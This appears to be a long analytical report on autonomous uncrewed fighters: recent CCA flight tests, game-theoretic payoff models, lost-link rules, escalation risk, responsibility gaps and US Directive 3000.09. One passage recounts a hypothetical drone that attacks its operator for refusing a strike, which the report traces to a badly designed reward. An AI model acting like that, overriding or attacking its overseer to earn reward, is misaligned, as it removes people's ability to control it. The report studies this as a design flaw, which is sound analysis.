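Before any fighter controlled a CCA, General Atomics practised with its older MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 through a mock mission over Nevada in a company-funded test, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A second test, announced in February 2026, used the government's own reference software. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the pilot told the drone to change its waypoints, fly patrols, manoeuvre and engage simulated threats.

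In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot did the same with one real CCA, a YFQ-44A. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software carried them out by manoeuvring and performing simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The Air Force plans to pair CCAs with F-22s first and is considering several other fighters.

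The pilot decided what to do and the software decided how to fly. In the models described so far, a "high-level directive" could do several things. It could pick a row of a matrix, as an order to attack from the north would. It could select a flying skill for the software to use, as the commander policy of Selmonaj and colleagues does. It could also change the payoffs. In the earlier example of the tight and wide turns, an order to keep speed up would raise the weight on speed, which can change the best turn.

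A pilot who picks a plan knows roughly what the aircraft will do, while one who changes the weights knows its goals but may not foresee its manoeuvres. The commands in the MQ-20 tests, such as waypoints and patrols, look more like choices of a plan. The Air Force has not described the October orders in enough detail to tell which kind they were.

One pilot directing one drone is also an easy case. Trevithick and Altman note that the service still has problems to solve. One that *TWZ* has covered is that data could overwhelm pilots controlling CCAs, as a general has warned. A pilot with four drones must either give four times as many orders or give broader ones, which leave more of the fight to the software.

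### Several CCAs at once

The October test had one CCA, so its software did not have to coordinate with another drone. That coordination came on 26 October 2026, when Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported the flight on 10 November. The flight date comes from Shield AI, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026).

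It is the closest any public flight has come to the team models in this report, but very little is known about it. Shield AI has not published how many enemies there were, whether they were real or simulated, how the aircraft shared information, or who assigned the targets, if there were any. Flying in formation requires little joint decision-making, because each aircraft can hold a set distance from its neighbour. Dividing targets without a central controller is harder, especially when the link between aircraft fails. To test this, a flight would need to cut the link on purpose and compare the results with and without it.

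According to Lenta.ru's *Ведомые БПЛА ВВС США выполнили совместные маневры воздушного боя* (2026), a summary of the *Defense News* report, Shield AI vice-president Todd Wesley (name transliterated from Russian) claimed that the Air Force would soon be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Frequent updates could make a team harder to exploit, since an enemy might have prepared for an outdated version. But each update also creates a new policy that may have new weaknesses, and training an opponent to look for them can take far longer than a night. The X-62A programme took about nine months to complete its 21 flights.

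### Emerald Flag

The Air Force next sent CCAs to a large exercise with crewed aircraft. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Exercise Emerald Flag, Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December 2026. The Air Force confirmed the departure but withheld further details for security reasons.

No results were public by then, so Emerald Flag had added only a long flight by four aircraft of two types. Its value will depend on what the Air Force measures, which could include whether drones from different manufacturers cooperate or how many of them a pilot can direct while also fighting. It will be weaker evidence of how the software would perform against an enemy that has had time to study it, unless the opposing crews get several attempts against the same version.

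### Who decided, flight by flight

| Date | Aircraft | What software did | What a person decided | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | One simulated F-16 | Flew and fired | Nothing during the fight | Everything |
| September 2023 | One X-62A | Flew a close fight | Whether to switch the software off | Weapons |
| May–June 2025 | One Gripen E | Manoeuvred and signalled when to fire | Whether to fire | The missile, and the opponent at first |
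| November 2025 | One Kızılelma | Not disclosed in detail | Probably the launch | Nothing, but the target was a drone |
| December 2025 | One MQ-28 | Adjusted its position | The launch, from an E-7A | Nothing, but the target was a drone |
| July 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Ran the firing sequence | The launch | The target |
| Early October 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Carried out the orders | High-level orders, from an F-22 | Combat tasks |
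| 26 October 2026 | Several CCAs | Flew in formation and carried out long-range tactics | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Software fired without a person's approval in only one entry, where everything was simulated. In every later case where it is known who decided to fire, a person did. The decisions that companies and air forces have handed to software in real aircraft are mostly about movement, which is also the subject of Garcia and colleagues' steering game. Nobody has publicly shown software in a real uncrewed fighter dividing live targets among a team, which is what most of the matrix games are for.

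### What China has shown

China has shown similar aircraft but has published much less about their flights. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, trucks carried several types of large uncrewed combat aircraft, some apparently meant for air-to-air fighting. Later that year the Chinese air force released footage of a GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic-warfare aircraft. Neither the parade nor the footage showed who controls these drones or how much of their decision-making is automated.

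In 2023, Chinese researchers also reported a real flight in which a small drone flown by an AI program beat another flown remotely by a person, in a close-range fight that lasted about a minute and a half. Like the X-62A tests, the fight was one against one and without live weapons, but the aircraft were much smaller and cheaper.

Much of the open research on team games comes from Chinese institutions, including Beihang, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese universities publish their equations, but nobody outside has seen the aircraft fight. American companies publicise flights without releasing the equations behind them.

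### What is inside Hivemind?

Shield AI says that Hivemind replaces a human pilot or operator and lets uncrewed systems sense, decide and act. Unlike an autopilot on a fixed route, it can avoid or engage moving obstacles, respond to surprises and carry out tactics with other drones and crewed aircraft. The contract covers several aircraft working together "under human supervision". This describes what the program is supposed to do, and it could use any of the methods in this report.

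Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021 and so gained people with experience of reinforcement learning for air combat. This makes learned behaviour in Hivemind plausible, but it does not establish how the version aboard the CCAs chooses its tactics. Software can also combine learned and hand-written parts, and Jiang's swarm tests showed that hand-written rules are not necessarily the weaker option.

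No public source links Hivemind, or any other software flying on the CCAs, to an equilibrium model. None gives a payoff matrix or an exploitability figure for the software, or claims that it computes a Nash or correlated equilibrium. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, an article for Shield AI by a retired F-16 pilot, begins from the lesson that "the enemy gets a vote". Game theory starts from the same idea, but fighter pilots learn it without game theory, so the phrase is not evidence that Hivemind uses an equilibrium model.

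Watching the flights would help only a little. In the high/low game, Blue's equilibrium is to attack high 40% of the time. If the software went low in ten attacks in a row from the same starting position, an observer could be fairly sure that it was not playing the equilibrium mix, which would produce such a run only 0.6% of the time. But telling the 40% mix reliably from an even split would take roughly 200 attacks. Real sorties rarely begin in the same position, and nobody has announced anything close to 200 comparable ones.

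## What is handed over when a machine plays the game

The software on the CCAs works toward goals that somebody set before take-off, whatever method it uses. A pilot who breaks off an attack weighs the chance of hitting the enemy against the chance of dying, usually without putting a number on either, but a program that chooses by payoffs needs those numbers in advance.

### Who sets the payoffs?

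Suppose Blue can press its attack or hold back, and Red can press or withdraw. The table gives made-up figures for the average number of aircraft each side loses.

| | Red presses | Red withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Blue presses | Red loses 0.6, Blue loses 0.5 | Red loses 0.1, Blue loses 0 |
| Blue holds | Red loses 0.3, Blue loses 0.2 | Neither loses any |

Blue's payoff is the number of aircraft Red loses minus *w* times the number Blue loses, where *w* is the weight of one Blue aircraft relative to one Red aircraft. Blue maximises this payoff and Red minimises it.

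| | Red presses, *w* = 0.4 | Red withdraws, *w* = 0.4 | Red presses, *w* = 1.5 | Red withdraws, *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue presses | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Blue holds | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *w* = 0.4, pressing is better whatever Red does. At *w* = 1.5, pressing could give Blue a payoff of −0.15 and holding guarantees 0, so the safest choice is to hold. The aircraft, the missiles and the odds are the same in both cases, and the choice changes only because *w*, a design parameter, is different.

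Pressing is always Blue's better choice while *w* is below 1, so raising *w* from 0.4 to 0.9 does not change Blue's behaviour. Between 1 and 1.5 the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, and small changes in *w* have a large effect. Blue attacks 62% of the time at *w* = 1.1, 37.5% at 1.2 and 21% at 1.3.

The main objection to handing over the choice of weight is that the right value depends on why the fight is happening. An aircraft protecting an airliner should probably accept more risk than one on a routine patrol, and a designer can't know years ahead which mission it will fly. Uncrewed aircraft also lower the weight, because part of their appeal is that an air force can accept losing them. If a commander replaced crewed aircraft at *w* = 1.5 with drones at *w* = 0.4 and changed nothing else, the new force would attack in situations where the old one held back.

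Pilots have weights too, though, and nobody can inspect them. A senior officer can read a written *w*, argue about it and reset it for each mission, as Jiang's variable weights were meant to allow. But an officer who sees only "0.9" on a screen cannot tell that 1.3 would change an attack from certain to unlikely. The officer needs to see what the software would do at each setting.

The payoff also has gaps that no value of *w* can fill. An enemy aircraft counts 1 whether or not it carries a person. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its operator for refusing permission to strike. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported that the story was a thought experiment and no such test had taken place. But it describes a real kind of mistake, because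 a payoff that rewards strikes and gives nothing for obeying a refusal makes the operator's refusal a pure loss for the drone.

### Testing a machine that tosses coins

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that many weapons that use AI are black boxes. Randomising seems to make this worse. Given the same radar picture, the software might attack high one day and low the next, so a tester who repeats a trial can't expect the same result. Investigators asking why the aircraft went high would learn only that a random number came out below 0.4.

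The tester can check the probabilities instead. In the high/low game, the software is working correctly if it gives the high route a probability of 0.4. If it also logs its inputs, version number, probabilities and random number, an investigator can replay the decision and get the same action, which isn't possible with a pilot.

Explicit probabilities help testers find even rare errors. Suppose that in one situation a policy gives a probability of 0.1% to firing at a friendly aircraft. A tester who watched 1,000 runs of that situation would have a 37% chance of never seeing the error, but would find it on the first run by reading the probabilities. The designer could then block the action.

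But this works for only one situation at a time, and a learned policy takes in positions and speeds that vary continuously, so nobody can check every combination. A neural network that never randomises has the same problem, so randomness is not the cause.

The log also has to be kept from the enemy, since anyone who knows the settings of the random number generator can predict its next numbers. An air force could keep the settings on the ground and change them for every flight. But if the aircraft doesn't come back, investigators could reconstruct its random numbers and would still lack its sensor readings, and they need both to reconstruct a decision.

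It matters more what the software randomises over. Varying the route is ordinary good practice for a pilot. At *w* = 1.2, the press/hold program randomises over whether to attack at all, and attacks three times in eight. In an equilibrium, all the moves that a mixed strategy uses have the same expected payoff, so the program's calculations contain no reason for attacking on a particular occasion that could be given to a dead pilot's family.

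A designer could forbid the software to randomise over whether to attack. At *w* = 1.2, always holding and always pressing each guarantee Blue a payoff of 0, while the mixture of the two guarantees 0.0375. The ban would therefore lower Blue's guaranteed payoff by the equivalent of one enemy aircraft in about 27 fights.

### When the link to the human fails

Armed forces should assume that their communications will fail in places, Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Losey's *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (2023). The philosopher Robert Sparrow expected such failures to take people out of the decision. In *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), he described the link to a human overseer as an obvious weak point and an early target. He also thought that survival decisions would often have to be made too quickly for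 a person, especially in air combat, and that once one country had weapons that worked without supervision, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow.

A drone that loses contact can stop attacking and wait, return to base, finish only the attacks that a person has already approved, or fight on. In an example with made-up numbers, Blue's payoff is 0.5 while the link works. Without the link, waiting is worth −0.1 because the drone is exposed, returning is worth 0, finishing approved attacks is worth 0.25, and fighting on is worth 0.4. Jamming makes Red easier to find, which adds 0.2 to Blue's payoff.

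| Blue's rule for a lost link | Payoff if Red leaves the link alone | Payoff if Red jams it | Red's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 0.5 | 0.1 | Jam |
| Return | 0.5 | 0.2 | Jam |
| Finish approved attacks | 0.5 | 0.45 | Jam |
| Fight on | 0.5 | 0.6 | Leave it alone |

If a drone goes home when it loses its link to the operator, Red can remove it from the battle by jamming that link. The best argument for having the drone keep fighting is that Red has no reason to jam a drone that fights equally well without its operator. The link then survives, and the operator stays in control.

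The argument depends on Red knowing the rule and believing it. Links also fail because of terrain, weather or faults, and the drone would then fight unsupervised without any jamming. The payoffs also leave out mistakes. Suppose fighting on without a person adds a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner, a loss Blue counts as equal to 50 enemy aircraft. Blue's payoff from fighting on under jamming then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A Red that doesn't care about the airliner still has no reason to jam. But a Red that gains as much from the disaster as Blue loses will jam, and Blue would then do better to bring the drone home.

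Finishing approved attacks looks like the best compromise in this example, since it is only 0.05 worse than fighting on. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons bars an uncrewed semi-autonomous system that loses contact from selecting and engaging new targets by itself. But an approval can become outdated, because the target may have turned for home or the drone may have lost it and picked up a different aircraft. An approval therefore probably needs a time limit measured in seconds or minutes.

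People can also set limits before launch that need no link. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target on its own, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Jamming doesn't affect such a map, but the map won't show who has entered the area since it was drawn.

Such a limit may restrict very little, as drones used in the war in Ukraine show. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. A person chose the field, but the drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". These drones attacked people on the ground, which is a much simpler task than air combat.

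Even with a working link, the human's decision may depend on the machine. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display labels each aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame for acting on it. The same doubt applies to the Gripen pilot, who would have fired when Helsing's agent gave the signal.

### Can two systems escalate faster than people can stop them?

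Some strategists fear a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that a small incident becomes a large one before anyone intervenes. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out this argument and wider worries about AI and deterrence.

An exchange could escalate before a supervisor can stop it if each response is stronger than the last. In a simple model, two hostile formations take turns responding to each other, with one response every two seconds, each 10% stronger than the one before. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice, understand and order a stop, there will have been 15 responses by then, and the exchange will be more than four times as intense as when it began. If each response were 10% weaker, the exchange would shrink to about a fifth of its original intensity in the same time.

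So speed makes escalation worse only if the rules for responding already escalate. Restraint by one side can also be enough to prevent escalation, if it is strong enough. If Red responds to each move with 1.2 times its intensity and Blue with 0.8 times, the intensity falls by 4% with each pair of responses and the exchange slowly dies down. But Blue doesn't know Red's rule, and could lose the fight by responding too weakly to a real attack.

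The best-known evidence on this comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The researchers used it to study whether decisions made at machine speed would lead conflicts to escalate at that speed. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems.

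In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong said in a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, that the machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. The team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but Wong described it as a different game after the first human deaths.

The players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve. This resembles the game at the narrow gap, where an aircraft that visibly cannot yield forces the other to yield, unless the other visibly cannot yield either. A player who wanted to look determined therefore had a reason to reduce human control.

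The report is explicitly exploratory, and one game is weak evidence. The game had one scenario, and there was no matching game with crewed forces to show whether the players would have escalated anyway. As in any such exercise, the machines' behaviour came from the game's rules and players, not from real software. The game can show that a path to escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

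CSIS used a stronger design in 2023, running crisis games as a randomised trial. Different levels of AI capability made no observable difference to the players' strategies. This is some reassurance about how people plan when they know that AI is involved, but little evidence about weapons that respond to one another within seconds. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in particular actions, including how much violence they chose. Those models are long out of date and were not designed to fly aircraft.

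### Moves that are missing from the table

RAND's researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Models of air combat have a more basic problem: they rarely include such signals. An algorithm can choose only from the moves its designers included. The models let aircraft steer, choose targets, fire, evade or leave, but hardly any let them warn an opponent, ask a human or accept a surrender.

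In the press/hold game, Blue gains 0.1 and loses nothing by pressing against a Red that withdraws, so it always does better to attack a retreating enemy, whatever the value of *w*. At *w* = 1.5, Blue holds only because Red might press. If the designers subtract more than 0.1 from Blue's payoff for attacking a withdrawing enemy, the outcome changes even at *w* = 0.4. Red then does best to withdraw, Blue does best to hold, and the encounter ends without a fight.

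A game can include asking a human as one of the machine's moves. Suppose Blue meets an aircraft that is hostile with probability 0.9. Destroying a hostile aircraft is worth 1, destroying a friendly one is worth −10, and leaving either alone is worth 0. Attacking without asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If Blue asks, the operator always identifies the aircraft correctly, but the delay reduces the value of attacking a hostile one to 0.7, so asking is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

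If the software could not ask an operator, it would attack when it was 95% sure, for an expected payoff of 0.45, and would hit a friendly aircraft one time in twenty. If it could ask, it would do so unless it was more than about 97% sure. This assumes that the operator is free to answer, which may not be true of a pilot who is fighting while directing four drones.

A warning is useful only if the other side understands it. Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security ran a wargame on encounters between uncrewed craft and found the existing rules of the road inadequate, according to Breaking Defense. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping a lookout on duty around the clock, and others cover only crewed craft. Shugart sees agreed rules as the best way to reduce accidents and escalation by algorithm. Like the signal at the narrow gap, such rules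 could help both sides, since neither wants an accidental war.

### Could anyone fairly take the blame?

Sparrow's main argument begins with a hypothetical case in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it had reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates for that responsibility.

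- The programmers may have warned buyers about the system's limits. They also cannot predict or control the choices of a machine that learns from experience, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land. The more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does.
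- The machine cannot be a proper object of punishment unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy or remorse, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not responsible for what they do. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the victims, who have nobody to hold to account, or to an officer, who is blamed for something they could not control.

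Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that whether the gap exists depends on how autonomous the machine really is. Sparrow himself thought that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and that randomness alone does not make a machine autonomous. By that standard, a program that solves the press/hold game and draws a random number is far from autonomous enough to create the gap.

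Sparrow imagines that the aircraft might have bombed the prisoners because it calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. In a game model, somebody would have had to assign a penalty to guarding prisoners but none to killing people who had surrendered. A careful designer should have caught that, and Sparrow allows that negligent programmers are to blame. A learned policy is a harder case because it can develop habits nobody intended, as when Jiang's drones ended up hovering at a safe distance, and such a habit could be deadly. But a policy that is frozen before take-off doesn't learn in flight as Sparrow's machine does, so testers can at least examine the same policy that will fight.

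Several replies put the blame back on the commander. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander had enough control to be blamed, having chosen whether to activate the weapon and been able to foresee that a system acting by itself might make errors. Sparrow would presumably answer that foreseeing some error is not the same as foreseeing the particular error that occurred. The paper's argument seems right for a commander who knew that a system sometimes misidentified aircraft and sent it into busy airspace. It is weaker where the system had passed every reasonable test.

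Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* treats an autonomous weapon as a tool that can be neither praised nor blamed, and argues that the existing morality of war is enough to find who is at fault for any wrongful killing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea behind the responsibility gap, a machine that truly decides yet bears no responsibility, is incoherent. The best answer to this is Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, who do make decisions but aren't held fully responsible for them.

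The military could also spread the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command solves the problem because it already divides responsibility among many people. For a drone, the shares might belong to whoever set *w*, whoever approved the software and whoever sent the drone out. Each of them may then have only a small share of the responsibility and a good excuse. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that decide by combining their members' judgements on several criteria. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility, then one person must be deciding the outcome alone. The theorem doesn't apply directly to an air force, which is not a voting committee, but it suggests that sharing a decision may conflict with keeping someone fully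 responsible for it.

Another proposal is for a person of high standing to accept responsibility in advance, whatever the machine does. This would guarantee that someone answers to the public, but it wouldn't make that person guilty. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's duty to prevent harm beforehand. A minister who resigns may close the gap in public accountability but not the one in culpability.

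The same paper cites Danaher's argument that gaps can sometimes be desirable because they relieve people of tragic moral choices. That might comfort a pilot choosing between two bad options, but it is hard to see what it offers the relatives of soldiers killed after surrendering, who Sparrow thinks are owed an explanation. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes an ongoing debate between "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb it.

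The replies are weakest on the problem of speed. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a commander's legal responsibility for a subordinate's crime can depend on what the commander should have known. A system that acts at machine speed may give no warning before the harm is done. An inquiry would then have to look at decisions made before the flight and establish, for example, who set *w* at 0.4 and whether that person knew this value meant attacking.

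## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out what the US armed forces must do before they develop or use weapons with autonomous functions. It is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version on 25 January 2023.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year afterwards, to keep pace with AI. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon is also setting up an organisation to use autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command around the start of October, and a later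 memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Who selects the target

The definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's formal title, sort weapons by who selects the target.

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".
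- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its design lets operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system has a narrower purpose, which is to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A supervised weapon is still autonomous, because a person who can veto a shot has not chosen the target. The new definition replaces "human operator" in the 2012 version with "operator", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the choice still belongs to a human.

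The directive defines an autonomous system by what the weapon can do, and a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets seems to fit both definitions if an air force intends to use it only against targets a pilot has chosen. The directive also relies on practice when it classifies homing missiles that lock on after launch, which count as semi-autonomous if crews' tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

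### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot, although people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, corrected a news report that made this mistake and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy.

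The judgment can therefore come well before the shot, when a commander picks an area and a time limit, or when somebody sets the weight *w* on losing an aircraft. Some of the other requirements limit this. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or get further instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

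Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technology. A log could make software that plays a mixed strategy auditable, but personnel would have trouble explaining why the software attacked on one occasion and held back on another.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Both categories must go through realistic tests "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is a higher standard than a win rate against fixed opponents and comes close to an exploitability test, which the papers on learned air-combat teams did not report. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, such as the hovering of Jiang's simulated drones.

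The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the directive explicitly states that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. Someone therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, much as someone has to choose *w*.

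If the standard were one wrong target in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without a mistake to be 95% confident that the weapon met it. That is enough only if the tests resemble the war, but an adaptive enemy will look for conditions the testers missed.

The directive also requires testing of software changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to make sure that they have not weakened critical safety features. This could affect Shield AI's idea of overnight updates. The directive encourages automated testing and simulation, some of which might be done overnight, but a change that creates a new operating state can require further tests of how the weapon behaves in that state.

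The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of the oversight. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for fielding.

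Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that these arrangements work. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so sending an aircraft to an exercise like Emerald Flag would not by itself trigger the second review.

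An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. The directive's text is unclear on whether retraining a neural network on new fights would require a new review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A later law requires the Pentagon to give notice of a waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

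Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver. In 2023 the Pentagon refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

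Four uses do not need the senior review, though the testing rules still apply:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets (equipment, not people) in local defence of bases with personnel or of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
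4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Its wording is looser than that for crewed aircraft because it does not mention local defence or time-critical attacks. An uncrewed escort that chose its own targets to protect an F-35 would be exempt only when intercepting a time-critical attack, but one protecting another drone would not face that condition.

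The word "defending" is hard to apply to long-range air combat, where an aircraft may protect itself best by firing first. In the press/hold game, pressing could also be the move that protects the formation. The directive also leaves open whether a crewed enemy fighter is a materiel target, although an incoming missile or an enemy drone clearly is.

An uncrewed fighter could have both a pilot-approved attack mode and a supervised mode for defending itself. Its makers might argue that the aircraft needs no senior review because each mode falls under a separate exemption. The directive does not address this combination. It calls for the Pentagon to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and the working group that supports the reviews advises only when asked on whether a review is needed.

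### Three ways to run a team of uncrewed fighters

The categories are easier to judge against a particular team.

| How the team works | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot approves each target | Semi-autonomous | Not needed if the aircraft have no autonomous mode |
| A pilot approves a group of targets and the aircraft divide them | Semi-autonomous, if the group is specific enough | Not needed if the aircraft have no autonomous mode |
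| The aircraft select targets after losing the link | Autonomous | Needed before development and before fielding |

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, suggest them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator approves each target. An aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous if a pilot names the target and the software launches once the chance of a hit reaches a set minimum.

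It is less clear how much thought an approval needs. If software suggests a target and the pilot presses a button half a second later, the pilot has formally selected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for the human decision, with exceptions for time-critical defence and waivers for commanders. If the rule applied to each target separately, approving four would take at least 20 seconds, which would give a pilot in a fast fight a strong reason to approve all four at once.

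The directive lets an operator approve a group of targets. A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A weapon therefore remains semi-autonomous if it is permitted to attack four particular fighters, but not if it is permitted to attack any enemy fighter in a certain area.

Within the group, the aircraft may use a matrix game, the Hungarian algorithm or a shared random draw to decide which aircraft attacks which target. Whether the software is then selecting targets depends on how literally one reads the directive, which defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Read literally, that definition covers a program that sends Blue 1 after Red A, so the team would be autonomous.

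The better reading is that the pilot has already made the selection. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions target groups separately from individual targets, which would be pointless if a person still had to select each member of the group. There are also old precedents. CNAS (2021) describes missiles that release smaller guided munitions over a group of targets chosen by a person, and each munition then picks its own target within the group.

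When the pilot approves more targets than the drones have missiles, the software that divides the targets also chooses which aircraft to attack. Four drones with one missile each can divide four approved targets in 24 ways, but the same four aircraft are attacked every time. With six approved targets there are 360 ways, and the software also decides which two aircraft not to attack. The directive's permission to prioritise selected targets probably covers this choice too, since the pilot has accepted an attack on any of the six.

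Group approval is harder to apply when the group changes. If two more aircraft join the four, or the four split up and mix with others, software has to work out which ones the pilot approved. If an aircraft attacks a newcomer without the pilot's approval, it has selected that target itself.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the directive to cover software as well as the weapons it commands. They argue that a program that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike can select and engage targets in exactly the directive's sense, wherever the program runs. The argument is convincing when the program decides what belongs on the target list, but much weaker when a pilot has approved the list and the program only allocates the targets on it. Sari notes that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves, so we cannot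 resolve the question from the directive's text alone.

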